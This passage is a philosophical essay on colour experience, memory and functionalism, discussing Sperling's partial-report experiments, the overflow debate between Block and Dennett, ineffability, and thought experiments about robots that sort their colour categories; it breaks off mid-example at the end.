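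This implies that a chip can look one way alone and another way next to its neighbour. Mandik appeals to the effect of surroundings, which can make the same paint chip look grey or bright yellow. Olkkonen and Allred's experiment also showed that surroundings strongly affect how colours look, but it suggests that memory changes the effect. They sometimes gave the two patches different backgrounds, one grey and one bluish, which made the same hue look different on each. When two seconds also separated the patches, the shift averaged only 42% of what they had predicted by adding the effects of background and delay. So surroundings can't fully explain what happens over a delay. Precision also fell over the delay when the two backgrounds were the same, although even then each patch appeared without its neighbour.

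To deal with this last complication, Mandik imagines an experiment in which Ana always sees both chips together. In the first display the darker chip is on the left, and in the second it is on the right. She has to say whether the chip on the right is the same colour as before. Each shade has the same neighbour both times, so if she still can't tell, the first version of the reply can't explain her failure. Mandik treats this as a serious weakness in the reply. But the design is also flawed, because Ana might remember that the right-hand chip used to be the lighter one. If she knew that the experimenter was using only two shades, she could work out the answer from that. Darkening both chips by the same small amount would be better, because she couldn't then work out the answer from the relation between them.

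Mandik's second version is that Ana's experience never specifies an exact shade. When she sees the chips together, she experiences one as some shade of light blue darker than the other's, just as someone can know that a shirt was light blue without knowing which shade. In his imagined experiment she has such an experience twice, and neither settles whether the darker chip is exactly the same shade as before. This version also better handles the series of shades in which each matches the next, because it doesn't require shades that can't be told apart to fall under exactly the same concepts.

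In favour of the second version, Mandik says that people who see similar colours one after the other are usually unsure whether they are the same. If the colours had looked exactly alike, he would expect people to say so with some confidence. This is a good reason to prefer the second version to the first, but noisy memory would produce the same uncertainty. On Bays and colleagues' account, Ana would be unsure because the state left by the first chip fits a range of shades, even if her experience of the chip had been exact.

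Raffman had already objected to views of this kind. People have exact concepts for a few colours, such as a pure yellow with no trace of red or green, but only rough ones for an ordinary orange-yellow. If experience were only as exact as the concepts people apply, pure yellow should look more exact than orange-yellow. But nobody notices such a difference, and both look like fully specific colours.

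Mandik replies that people may fail to notice the difference because they aren't applying a concept of exactness to their experiences. He also suggests why every colour seems exact. Someone who hears a man's voice in the next room will think that some particular man is there without having a thought about any particular man. Likewise, when Ana reflects on her experience, she may think that the chip has some exact shade, although her experience doesn't specify which.

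The reply shows that the second version is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people would miss the difference. Anyone who has followed Raffman's argument has the concept of exactness and can try applying it to a pure yellow and an orange-yellow. If the two experiences differed in this respect, such a person might be expected to notice, but Raffman's point is that people look for the difference and don't find it. Mandik could say that introspection is bad at detecting this feature. He would then be relying on the same unreliability that makes it hard to use introspection against him.

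The time course of forgetting provides evidence that doesn't depend on introspection. If Ana never experienced exact shades when she saw a chip alone, her performance should be poor from the start, with little room to decline. If she experienced them and then forgot them, her performance should get worse as she waits. Variability grows over the first few seconds, which supports the second explanation. This evidence is not decisive, because Mandik could say that the brain briefly stores more about a shade than the person experiences. But he then needs a reason, other than its fit with his theory, to think that this extra detail is unconscious.

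### A hundred colours and a detector of differences

Papineau's *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* (2015) develops a similar idea with more attention to the brain. He proposes that colour experience has two sources. One process sorts single surfaces into perhaps a hundred categories, a number he offers only as an illustration. The other registers differences between adjacent surfaces, even within the same category. On this account, Ana could see directly that one chip is bluer without first having a distinct experience of each shade. Two neighbouring shades of orange, seen side by side, could then look just like another neighbouring pair a few steps further along the spectrum.

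Papineau suggests why vision might work like this. A hundred categories are plenty for recognising a ripe cherry or a friend's dog, and finer ones would get in the way because colours vary from one cherry to the next. But even the smallest difference in colour is useful for finding the edges of objects. He also cites people with cerebral achromatopsia, who have lost the ability to see hues because of brain damage. They say everything looks black, white and grey, but they can still detect a boundary between two surfaces that differ only in the wavelength of the light they reflect. Other patients can no longer perceive form but still experience hues.

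These cases are good evidence that the brain can detect a colour difference without producing two experiences of hue, but they don't show how many hues a healthy person can experience. Damage could separate the process that sorts surfaces from the detection of edges whether that process has a hundred possible results or a hundred thousand.

Papineau's argument gets some of its force from the fact that people can discriminate a million or more shades side by side but, he says, can reliably compare only a few dozen across time. The memory noise in the worked example is too small to produce such a large drop. It makes the smallest difference that Ana can reliably detect √3 times as large. If that happened in hue, brightness and saturation, the number of discriminable shades would fall from a million to about 190,000. To reduce a million to a few dozen, the smallest detectable difference would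 have to grow about thirtyfold in each of the three.

However, the figure of a few dozen comes from a 1955 study by Hamwi and Landis in which people remembered colour chips for between 15 minutes and 65 hours, so it is weak evidence of how much they forget in the first few seconds. Papineau allows that people may have many more colour experiences than they can match across time, and that memory limits may explain the rest of the gap. His view and the memory explanation could therefore both be partly right. An experiment could separate them by showing people a pair of neighbouring shades, replacing it after a very short delay with another pair whose shades differ by the same amount, and testing whether people notice the change.

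### Identity across time

Metzinger accepts Raffman's interpretation that people do experience exact shades and then forget them, and he uses it to argue against a traditional idea of qualia. He takes the idea from C. I. Lewis, who in 1929 described qualia as recognisable qualities that can recur in different experiences. According to Lewis, people grasp these qualities directly and can't be wrong about them. Metzinger calls this the canonical concept. It implies that Ana can tell by introspection whether the quality she is experiencing now is one she experienced yesterday.

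People can't tell by introspection whether most exact shades are the same as ones they experienced earlier. Metzinger describes this as a lack of transtemporal identity criteria for the simplest contents of experience. Pure red, yellow, green and blue are exceptions, because people can recognise them again. He argues that the simplest contents exist, but that introspection provides no such criteria for most of them, so they are not what Lewis described and qualia in Lewis's sense do not exist.

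Metzinger accepts that Ana experiences an exact shade while she is looking at it. He thinks Lewis conflated a simple content with the separate experience of sameness that people often have when they see a familiar colour. This feeling that a colour is the same as yesterday's is real, but in most cases it isn't knowledge. Metzinger also thinks the limits of memory make biological sense. An animal needs to use colour to tell whether the fruit in front of it is ripe, but it would gain nothing by storing every shade it had ever seen.

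A summary table in Metzinger's book *Being No One* (2003) describes simple sensory contents as available to attention and voluntary control, but not to thought. He had concluded in 1998 that introspection will never supply a vocabulary for them. He thought researchers would have to find out what happens in the brain when someone sees a particular shade, and use those neural and functional facts to decide when two contents are the same.

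Ana's failure to recognise a shade shows only that she can't check whether her experience is the same as before. There may still be a fact about whether it is. Some readers take the argument further. *Conscious Entities' The Ego Tunnel pt 1* (2009), a review of one of Metzinger's later books, uses two greens that people can distinguish side by side but can't recognise separately afterwards to argue that no single thing consistently accompanies the experience of one of them. But in the worked example, the first chip has the same average effect on Ana every time she sees it, even though her memory is too noisy for her to recognise it reliably. Metzinger's own proposal also requires facts about sameness, since neuroscientists could not discover when two contents are the same if nothing made them the same.

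Roden, in *Nature's Dark Domain*, separates the two claims. He treats very fine shades, which he says Metzinger calls "Raffman qualia", as examples of "dark" phenomenology, meaning features of experience that the person can't grasp by introspection. If such features exist, people are not the final authorities on their own experiences, and careful self-observation can't describe those experiences completely.

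Neuroscientists could begin looking for the right criteria by using comparisons at a single time, even if nobody can tell them when two experiences at different times are exactly alike. They could show Ana many pairs of chips side by side, learn which differences in her brain's response go with differences she sees, and then look for the same differences between Monday's response and Friday's. This assumes that a response that goes with a certain look on Monday still goes with it on Friday. That is reasonable for one healthy brain over a few days, but Ana's memory is not precise enough to confirm it for exact shades.

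A functionalist can also compare exact shades across time by using Ana's success rates in side-by-side comparisons, which don't require her to remember anything. If an experimenter finds the same rates for a chip on Monday and on Friday, the chip plays the same part in her discriminations on both days. The rates alone would not reveal a shift that made every colour look bluer by less than her memory can detect. But she can also pick out the chip that looks pure green, with no yellow or blue in it, without remembering an earlier chip. After such a shift, she would choose a different one.

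If Ana's success rates, her choices of pure colours and everything else she can do were the same on both days, functionalists who define experiences by their effects would conclude that the chip looked the same to her. Someone who thinks phenomenal character depends partly on the vehicle could still suspect a difference, particularly if her brain's response to the chip had changed. Ana's poor memory for exact shades favours neither side here, because even a perfect memory could not reveal a difference that had no effect on what she believed or did.

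## Can there be an experience that memory never kept?

Ana forgot the exact shade of a chip within seconds, but she had already judged it turquoise. Other details fade before a person can form any judgement about them. Suppose Ana glances at a rack of twelve paint chips just as the shop lights fail. She is sure that she saw twelve colours, but she can describe only four. A functionalist who defines experiences by their effects on belief and speech might say that she experienced only the four colours her memory kept. But if memory determined what Ana saw, something that happened just after the lights failed could determine it too, because memory goes on changing after the event.

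### More letters than people can report

Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, tried to explain why people who see a group of letters for an instant insist that they saw more than they can remember. He showed five people cards printed with letters, or with letters and digits, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to report everything on a card, they got about four symbols right, whether the card held six or twelve. Longer exposures, up to half a second, made no systematic difference to the number.

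He then borrowed the logic of a school exam, which samples what students know. A high, middle or low tone told people which row to write down, and it usually came only after the card had gone. Because they could not predict the row, their average score for one row, multiplied by the number of rows, gave an estimate of how much of the whole card they had available. With three rows of four symbols, the averages were:

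| What people had to report | Symbols available, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The whole card | 4.3 |
| One row, with the tone just before the card appeared | 9.8 |
| One row, with the tone as the card disappeared | 9.1 |
| One row, with the tone a second later | about 4.6 |

Information about most of the card therefore outlasted the card itself, but nearly all the surplus had gone a second later.

Later researchers found that some of the visual record can last longer. In *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003), Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme showed people a display of rectangles, then a blank grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then a second display in which one rectangle might have turned. A cue showing where the change might be helped people detect it if the cue came at any point during the blank interval, but not once the second display had appeared. Cueing the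 wrong rectangle first and then the right one did not hurt performance, so attending to one rectangle had not destroyed the record of the others.

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, used up to 32 rectangles and estimated how many people had retained. If someone has stored K items out of N and guesses about the rest, then

K = N × (hit rate + correct rejection rate − 1)

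where the hit rate is the share of real changes the person reports and the correct rejection rate is the share of unchanged trials on which the person says that nothing changed. Someone who scores 90% and 85% with eight rectangles has a K of 6.

When the cue came after the second display, K stayed around four. When it came one second after the first display disappeared, K was at least twice as high, and some advantage remained at four seconds. Scores were nearly perfect when the cue came almost immediately, but only if the rectangles left a strong after-image, and a flash of light removed that benefit. The flash did not affect the longer-lasting store, but a new pattern of rectangles in the same places erased it. Sligte and colleagues therefore distinguish a brief iconic memory, a fragile store that lasts several seconds, and a sturdier store of about four items.

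The formula treats memory as all or nothing. In the main experiment each rectangle was either upright or on its side, so even an imprecise memory could produce the right answer. A high K shows that people kept some useful information about many rectangles, but not necessarily a precise record of each.

### Does experience outrun access?

Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is a matter of what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is a matter of a content's being available for thought, report and the control of action. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, asks how anyone could separate the brain basis of the first from the machinery that lets people report it. Sperling's result became central to his answer. Yang, in *Is Rich Phenomenology Fragmented?*, describes the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

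1. When the letters disappear, people still have information about the particular shapes of most of them.
2. People say that they saw all the letters.
3. Working memory has room for only three or four.
4. The best explanation is that people experienced the particular shapes of all the letters, and could report only those that reached working memory.

If this is right, experience overflows access. That conclusion conflicts with global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed into a theory of the brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and their results compete for a small workspace. The workspace broadcasts whatever wins to the rest of the system, including the processes for memory, planning and speech. A conscious content is simply one that is broadcast in this way. The theory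 is functionalist in spirit. Since the workspace holds about as much as working memory, the theory implies that people are conscious of the particular shapes of only a few letters at a time.

Functionalists don't have to require an actual broadcast, however. Consider two claims about Sperling's card:

For every letter, it is possible that the person reports it.

It is possible that the person reports every letter.

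Sperling's partial-report scores suggest that people could have reported almost any of the letters, since a tone could have picked out any row, although they could not report all of them together. A functionalist who requires only that each content of an experience be individually available for report can agree with Block that people experienced nearly all the letters. Tye's condition that a conscious content must be poised to affect belief allows this reading. Block could object that a letter in iconic memory is not yet poised, because attention must select it and working memory must store it before it can affect any belief. Many plainly unconscious states in early vision would also count as available if enough further processing were allowed. The functionalist therefore has to say how much processing may come between an experience and its first effect on belief, which Sperling's scores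 do not settle.

### Were the other letters ever clear?

Michael Cohen and Dennett suggested in 2011 that people experience the uncued letters only as letter-like shapes. Someone with a vague experience of twelve letters would still sincerely say they had seen twelve letters. Their brain might hold the exact shapes unconsciously until a tone drew their attention to one row. This account explains all the scores, and it resembles Mandik's suggestion that Ana can see a chip as turquoise without seeing it as any exact shade.

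Sid Kouider and his colleagues proposed that people experience fragments of the letters, such as a curve or a straight stroke. They added rotated letters, mirror-image letters and odd symbols to the display and covered it with a masking pattern half a second later. People then reported the row that a tone had indicated. On some trials they also chose the items they thought had been present from a set on the screen. They reliably recognised the odd symbols, whichever row the symbols had been in. But when a rotated R had been in an uncued row, they sometimes chose an ordinary R, and they made errors of this kind about 15% of the time. Kouider argued that they would not have made this mistake if they had experienced the exact shape.

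Block answered that the low contrast and the mask might explain the fragments, and that with such a modest error rate people still have enough information to tell about ten letters apart. Yang finds this answer weak, because similar experiments have found more errors than Block allows for. Yang argues instead that something other than a fragmentary experience could have caused the errors. Memory is an obvious candidate, since someone could see a backwards R clearly but remember it as an ordinary one by the time they chose.

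A different reply is that the cue changes what it is supposed to measure. Quilty-Dunn, in *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?*, discusses a version by Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum. They think short-term memory is a limited resource that people can spread over many items or concentrate on a few, rather than a fixed number of places. On this view, people may have only poor information about each letter until the tone leads them to improve it for one row. The cue may even affect what the visual system represents in the first place.

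Landman and colleagues' result with the misleading cue counts against this reply, because moving the resource to the wrong rectangle should have harmed memory for the right one. It is also hard to believe that what someone experienced stays undetermined for the four seconds during which Sligte and colleagues' cues still worked. A critic can more plausibly say that a late cue brings stored, unconscious information into a new experience.

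### A picture and a list

Quilty-Dunn argues that the early store holds information in a different format from working memory. An image-like representation, or icon, has parts that correspond to parts of the scene, and each part represents several properties at once. A photograph of Ana's rack shows thirty chips as easily as three, and the patch that shows a chip's colour also shows its position. A written list needs more words for every extra chip, and someone could erase a chip's colour from it but leave its position.

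Zohar Bronfman and his colleagues found evidence of such rich storage in 2014. Before showing people four rows of coloured letters, they cued one row and asked people to report a letter from it. People could also judge how varied the colours were in the rows they had been told to ignore. In working memory, by contrast, an object's properties can be lost separately. People who had forgotten the colour of a triangle could usually still report its orientation.

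Against Gross and Flombaum, Quilty-Dunn cites experiments in which people could judge the average size of sixteen circles but could not say whether any particular size had been among them. People can also judge the average expression of a group of faces, which seems to require representations of the faces and not just a record of the light reaching the eye. These results are good evidence that vision represents many items before a cue selects any, which supports the first step of Block's argument, but they do not show that those representations are conscious. Quilty-Dunn points out that if only the contents of working memory were conscious, and all perceptual representations were image-like, no visual representation would ever be conscious. He finds that conclusion implausible, but one can avoid it by allowing that some perceptual representations are list-like.

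The most sceptical critics say that researchers cannot study an experience that is never reported, because they find out about experience only through reports. Block proposes starting with cases in which people are completely confident about what they see, identifying the kind of brain process involved, and looking for the same process where there is no report. Sligte and colleagues describe a candidate, recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Disrupting it appears to abolish awareness even when the first forward sweep of signals is intact. Researchers disagree about whether recurrent processing within the visual areas is enough, or whether it must also involve frontal areas that support access and control. Both usually occur in the clear cases, so those cases alone cannot show whether the frontal areas are necessary. For now, the overflow argument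 depends on whether a rich experience explains people's confidence better than a vague one does, and the vague one explains it about as well.

### Two coffee tasters

The doubt in Sperling's experiment was about what people had experienced a moment earlier. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) raises a similar doubt about years of experience. In his example, Chase and Sanborn work for a coffee company, making sure that its coffee always tastes the same. Both used to love the coffee but no longer like it. Chase says that it tastes just as it did six years ago, but his standards have changed. Sanborn says that his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the processing behind them, so the coffee tastes different to him.

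Either could be mistaken. The taste may have shifted for Chase too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn may misremember the old taste, as people who go back to their first school are surprised at how small the desks are. To see why their dislike doesn't settle the matter, suppose that tastes lie on a single scale, and that a person's liking depends only on the distance between how the coffee tastes, t, and how they want it to taste, s:

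liking depends on |t − s|

Moving t three units one way has the same effect as moving s three units the other way. The taste and the standard could also both have changed, each accounting for part of the distance.

Dennett agrees that tests could help. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes earlier, nobody should trust his comparison with six years ago. An abnormality in the nerves leading from Sanborn's tongue would support his story. But Dennett argues that such evidence distinguishes only the extreme cases, because everything the tasters say and do reflects both how the coffee tastes and how they react to it.

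Dennett also imagines that a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test as he did before. Physiologists find that the adaptation took place in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Sugar may still taste salty to Chase, with his memories changed to match. Or the comparison may happen before the taste becomes conscious, so that sugar tastes sweet again. Dennett holds that neither Chase nor the physiologists could tell which.

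This threatens Shoemaker's use of memory to detect an inversion. If Ana wakes up and finds that turquoise looks reddish, a surgeon might have altered her colour experience, or only the memory links she uses to compare it with past experience. Shoemaker's George has a partial defence, because the first step of his inversion also changed which shades he could tell apart. Tampering with his memory links would not change how well he tells shades apart side by side. Once the inversion is complete, he can no longer get that evidence by testing which shades he can tell apart, and he has to rely on the record of the earlier steps.

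Dennett goes further and concludes that there is no taste, separate from all of Chase's reactions, that Chase could be right or wrong about. Chase's wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. Dennett answers those who insist that there must be an answer with the example of glasses that turn the visual field upside down. People adapt to them after several days, and he sees no reason to think that either their visual field has turned back or the rest of their mind has turned over.

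Functionalists can accept much of this and still hold that experiences can be the same. If Chase still sorts coffees exactly as he used to, the coffee has the same effect on his discriminations but a different effect on his preferences. Whether it "tastes the same" then depends on which effect the question is about. Someone who believes that the taste is a further fact, beyond these effects, will say that this answers a different question, and Dennett's cases show only that such a fact would be very hard to discover.

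### Changing the experience or changing the record

Dennett returned to the problem in *Time and the Observer* (1992), written with the neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne. They consider it on a scale of fractions of a second and discuss colour phi, an illusion that Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied after a question from Nelson Goodman. A red spot flashes, and about 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report a single moving spot that abruptly turns green halfway. But the brain has no information about the green spot until it appears, so it must add the change of colour afterwards.

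There seem to be two ways this could happen. On the account Dennett and Kinsbourne call Stalinesque, named for Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red spot, adds the movement and only then produces a conscious experience. The person correctly remembers an experience that was false from the start. On the account they call Orwellian, named for the rewriting of records in *1984*, the person briefly experiences two stationary spots, and the brain then replaces the memory of them with a memory of movement.

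Asking people to press a button as soon as they see red would not decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts, because both can explain the result. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed, and so would start to respond before the green spot had any effect. An Orwellian would conclude that they were already conscious of a stationary red spot, while a Stalinesque theorist would say that they began to press the button unconsciously. Both accounts also predict the same later reports, and their defenders can agree about which brain events occurred and when. Dennett and Kinsbourne call the dispute "a difference that makes no difference".

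They prefer what they call the Multiple Drafts model, in which different parts of the brain determine colour, shape and movement at different times and revise one another's results. No content becomes conscious by arriving at a single place in the brain, so there need not be an answer to whether the experience or the memory of it was revised. The brain only has to conclude that the spot moved, without filling in the missing movement. They likewise see no need to decide whether people in Sperling's experiment failed to perceive the missing letters or immediately forgot them.

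A realist about experience will reply that a difference may be real even if nobody can detect it. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept this for longer periods. They say that if someone tampered with your brain on Monday so that you remembered a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, you did not experience her on Sunday, even though you could not tell. Their case therefore has to rest on the claim that the brain has no boundary between what is conscious and what is not yet conscious. The realist can accept that the boundary is blurred, since midnight is clearly night even though night has no exact beginning. Becoming conscious might likewise take a tenth of a second, leaving some brief contents on the borderline and others clearly conscious or clearly not.

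The realist still has to explain the timing, and *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* raises two problems. If consciousness waits until the brain has finished revising, it is unclear how long each content must wait in case another revision comes. It is also unclear why experience isn't a jumble if each local result is conscious at once.

Brain evidence could help, but only together with a theory of consciousness supported by other cases. If recurrent processing in visual areas is enough for experience, and the red spot causes it well before the green spot appears, then the person saw a stationary red spot and the Orwellian account is right. If experience instead requires a global broadcast, and recordings show no broadcast until the brain has combined the two spots, then the Stalinesque account is right. The recordings might be the same in both cases, with the theories disagreeing about which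 recorded event is the experience.

Functionalists face the same choice, and they cannot settle it by what the person later remembers. Before the green spot appears, a state carrying information about a stationary red spot can already start a button press, and later events cannot change that. A functionalist who thinks this role is enough for experience should say that the person saw the stationary spot and lost all memory of it. One who thinks experience requires a broadcast should say that the brain detected the spot but the person never saw it standing still.

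## Can the design of a mind explain why its experiences seem private and hard to describe?

Ana rings Ben to describe a paint chip he hasn't seen. She can say that it is turquoise, paler than the kitchen door and a good match for the tiles. If Ben had been blind from birth, he still wouldn't know what seeing the chip is like. Experiences seem ineffable, meaning that nobody can fully describe them, and private, because only Ana has hers. Many philosophers take these features as a sign that functionalism leaves something out. Others have argued that a mind with a suitable design would find its own states ineffable and private even if those states were purely functional. That design might also explain why it is so hard to say whether Ana and Ben have the same experience.

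### Warning lights and pictures

Jakab (2000), in *Ineffability of qualia*, starts from the difference between representations with parts and those without. Fazekas and Jakab, in *Sensory Representation and Cognitive Architecture*, illustrate it with a plane that is about to land. A camera can show the plane on a screen, or a single red light on a panel can signal that it is coming. Parts of the picture represent parts of the scene, so a viewer can describe the wings and the runway. The light indicates only that a plane is landing, and examining it more closely reveals nothing more about the plane.

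Jakab holds that many or most sensory experiences have no parts. To describe an experience, the brain has to convert it from a perceptual format into a linguistic one. It can't do this part by part if the experience has no parts, so it can only attach a word to the whole experience by association. Someone who has learned "blue" and "triangle" in this way can imagine a blue triangle on request, even if they have never seen one, because they have a word for each part. But no description will produce an experience of blue in someone who has never linked a word to it.

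On Jakab's account, orange has parts, because people can pick out red and yellow in it and can experience either without the other. Pure red has a hue, a brightness and a saturation (its vividness), but these don't count as parts, because nobody can experience one without the other two. By the same reasoning, Ana can give Ben some idea of turquoise by mentioning its parts, blue and green, but pure blue has no parts for her to mention.

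In *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, Metzinger and Walde doubt that experiences are ineffable because they lack parts. Suppose red turned out to consist of two simpler experiences. Those would need describing too, and so would any parts they had. Either the analysis ends in experiences without parts, which are ineffable, or it never ends and no description is complete. The argument shows that having parts would not be enough to make an experience describable. But Jakab already requires the listener to have words for the parts, so he can accept that every successful description relies on experiences the listener has had.

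Metzinger and Walde's evidence about uniform fields of colour is a stronger objection to atomism, because it suggests that colour experiences, unlike atoms, can't exist by themselves. When one colour fills a person's whole field of view, a set-up known as a Ganzfeld, the colour fades. After three minutes, about 80% of reports are of a field with no colour, and in a 1957 experiment five of 16 observers stopped having any visual experience. Metzinger and Walde conclude that colours, even the red and yellow in orange, are aspects of larger wholes and not building blocks. Their objection doesn't apply to Fazekas and Jakab's definition, which counts a representation as atomic if its vehicle has no parts that the processor using it treats as representations. Such a representation need not be able to occur alone. Fazekas and Jakab also say that atomism is only part of the explanation.

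Metzinger and Walde add that whether a state is atomic depends on which mental process uses it. They count thousands of shades as atoms for attention, but only the four pure colours, which people can recognise again, as atoms for thought. Jakab's explanation therefore works best for the pure colours. Ana could invent a word for one exact turquoise, but because of the memory limits Raffman described, she wouldn't know when to use it again.

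### Symbols with nothing inside

In his book *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher compares qualia to gensyms, short for "generated symbols", which a program in the language Lisp can create whenever it needs a tag that differs from every existing one. Suppose a robot tags tomatoes and fire engines with one gensym and lemons with another. It can test whether two tags are the same, but it can't inspect a tag's parts. If someone asks what makes the tomato tag the tag it is, the robot can report only which things have that tag and that it differs from the lemon tag. Drescher suggests that people are in a similar position with red, because they recognise it at once but can't say what its redness consists of. Open Philanthropy (2016) discussed the idea with him while investigating which beings deserve moral concern, and treated it as one kind of algorithm that might be a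 component of phenomenal consciousness.

If a programmer swapped the robot's two tags everywhere, including in its stored records, the robot would behave as before. Fazekas (2011) similarly claims that unstructured sensory representations could freely exchange causal roles within a system. He uses this to explain why a complete physical account of experience seems to leave something out. It would also explain why people find spectrum inversion so easy to imagine.

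Gensyms are an imperfect model of colour, because two gensyms are either the same or different, whereas orange looks more like red than like blue. A designer could deal with this by letting the robot combine a few basic tags in different proportions. Gensyms are also easier to remember, since a program can store one and recognise it perfectly a year later, whereas Ana forgets an exact shade within seconds. Gensyms are therefore a better model of her category "turquoise" than of how a particular chip looks to her.

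Dennett (2015), in *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, suggests that qualia seem simple because people perceive them at low resolution. If human vision were as poor at locating things as smell is, a passing bird would make the whole sky "go all birdish", and nobody could say what birdishness was. Training can improve the resolution. Wine enthusiasts, for example, learn to pick out elements of a taste that once seemed to have none. On this view, the tag has plenty of structure in the brain, but the process that reads it can't detect that structure. This is compatible with Fazekas and Jakab's definition, which counts a state as atomic if the processor detects no parts in it.

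### Is your category 7 my category 7?

Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley proposed a more detailed design in 2003, which Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, restate under the name "virtual machine functionalism". A running web browser is a virtual machine. Its states affect what the computer does, but programmers can describe them without mentioning transistors. Chrisley and Sloman think that minds have states of this sort, and that qualia are properties of the ones that lead people to think and talk about qualia. Their explanation of why qualia seem private has four steps:

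1. A system processes what it senses in stages, producing intermediate results. It overwrites some of these at once and keeps others for longer.
2. Internal monitors inspect some of the results. People seem to do something like this. If you look at a tree and gently wiggle your lower eyelid with a finger, you notice a movement, but you put it down to your way of seeing the tree and not to the tree.
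3. Without a teacher, the system sorts what its monitors find into categories, which depend on the differences it has met in its own history.
4. It uses the categories as concepts, and can think, for example, that it is now in a state of category 7.

The word "turquoise" has a public meaning because Ana and Ben can look at the same chip, but Category 7 gets its meaning only from its place among the system's other categories and from the monitors that apply it. In this way it is like the word "here", which refers to a different place for each speaker.

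Suppose two robots, A and B, each sort their colour states into eight categories and number the categories in the order in which they formed. An engineer records which hues activate each category, using a colour circle with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. A learned in an orchard, where it met many reds and yellows and few blues, so its category 7 covers everything from 150° to 270°. B learned in a harbour and divides the same range between category 2 (150–170°), category 7 (170–190°), category 5 (190–230°) and category 4 (230–270°). The engineer can look for A's category 7 in B in several ways:

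| Way of matching | Result in B |
|---|---|
| Same number | Category 7 |
| Category containing the middle of A's range (210°) | Category 5 |
| Same range of hues | No single category, but 2, 4, 5 and 7 together |

The engineer could know everything about both robots and still have three answers about which categories match. The number 7 means only that a category was the seventh to form, and no match is right until someone says what it is for. A similar problem could arise within one robot. If A moves to the harbour and keeps learning, it may split its old category 7, and then there may be nothing in the new scheme that matches the old category exactly.

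Chrisley and Sloman's argument applies even if B has A's design and an identical past, in which case all three methods would point to B's category 7. They hold that A still can't meaningfully ask whether B is in a state of A's category 7, because that concept comes from A's monitors sorting A's states, and those monitors can't sort B's. A can ask only whether B has a state that is related to B as category 7 is related to A. Chrisley and Sloman compare this to asking whether two places are the same when the frames of reference are moving relative to each other. A cup that stays on a train table for a minute is in the same place relative to the train but perhaps a mile away relative to the track. Asking whether it has moved makes no sense unless a frame is specified.

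The orchard and harbour case is convincing, but the case of the identical robots is less so. Chrisley and Sloman accept that virtual machine states are public and that an outside theorist can compare them. A person can also learn a concept from one sample and apply it elsewhere. For example, someone holding a stick can think "this length" and ask whether a stick in another country has the same length. Shoemaker likewise allowed that people can name a qualitative state by pointing to it in their own case. If category 7 tracks some property of A's states, the duplicate's states have that property too, whether or not A can check.

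Chrisley and Sloman would reply that sticks belong to a world everyone shares, while nothing outside A gives its concept any content. That explains why A couldn't teach the concept to anyone, but it doesn't show that the property A is tracking occurs only in A. By their own account, the privacy belongs to a way of thinking about qualia, not to qualia themselves. Mandik, whose view they reject, holds that two people who were duplicates in body and experience could each know what it is like to be the other.

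### One role, different fillers

Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, begins with three claims that each look true but can't all be true: the mental is functional, qualia are mental, and qualia are not functional. He resolves the inconsistency by comparing qualia with numbers.

In 1965 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf imagined two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn that numbers are sets. For Ernie, 3 is the set {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}, where ∅ is the empty set. For Johnny, 3 is {{{∅}}}. Their arithmetic agrees completely, but Ernie's 3 has three members and Johnny's has one. Benacerraf concluded that any object can serve as 3 if it has the right place in a suitable sequence, and that it is a mistake to ask which object 3 really is.

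Rapaport applies the same distinction to red. The role of red is functional, but something physical fills it, and Ana and Ben may fill it differently, just as different actors can play Hamlet. Descriptions convey only roles, so Ana can tell Ben that her shirt is the same red as a fire engine but not what fills the role of that red in her. Rapaport also gives an illustration from mathematics:

f(0) = q

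f(n + 1) = g(f(n))

The first line corresponds to the filler and the second to the functional theory. Replacing the starting value q with r changes the function but not the rule, which he compares to inverted qualia. A rule with no starting value is like absent qualia.

The comparison with recursion is awkward, because the starting value can affect every later result. If each step adds 2, starting from 0 gives the even numbers and starting from 1 gives the odd ones, whereas an inverted spectrum is supposed to make no difference to anything a person does. The comparison with sets avoids this problem, but mathematicians can safely ignore which set is used to define 3, and Rapaport admits that he is not content to treat qualia the same way.

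On his view, the question about Ana and Ben is at least factual, because it is about whether their brains fill the role in the same way. But no two brains fill it in exactly the same way, so he needs to say which physical differences matter, and the role doesn't determine which ones do. He also concedes that even if he knew what filled the role, he would not know why he experiences it as red and not as the sound of a bell.

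### Losing information on the way to words

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, look for the explanation in how much information the brain loses between an experience and a report. They measure the richness of a state X by its entropy, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which of its possible values X has:

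H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The ineffability of X is the information about it that some later state Y, such as a memory or a sentence, fails to preserve:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the information that X and Y share.

Ji and colleagues think that working memory loses much of the information because of attractors. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and keeps until something disturbs it. All the starting states that lead to the same attractor make up its basin, and basins don't overlap, so the network behaves like a ball that rolls to the bottom of whichever hollow it starts in. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained an artificial network to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The network developed an attractor for each of the eight possible combinations.

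Suppose that a glance at a chip can put Ana's brain into any of 1,024 equally likely states, and that her working memory then settles into one of eight attractors, each with a basin of 128 states. Writing A for the attractor,
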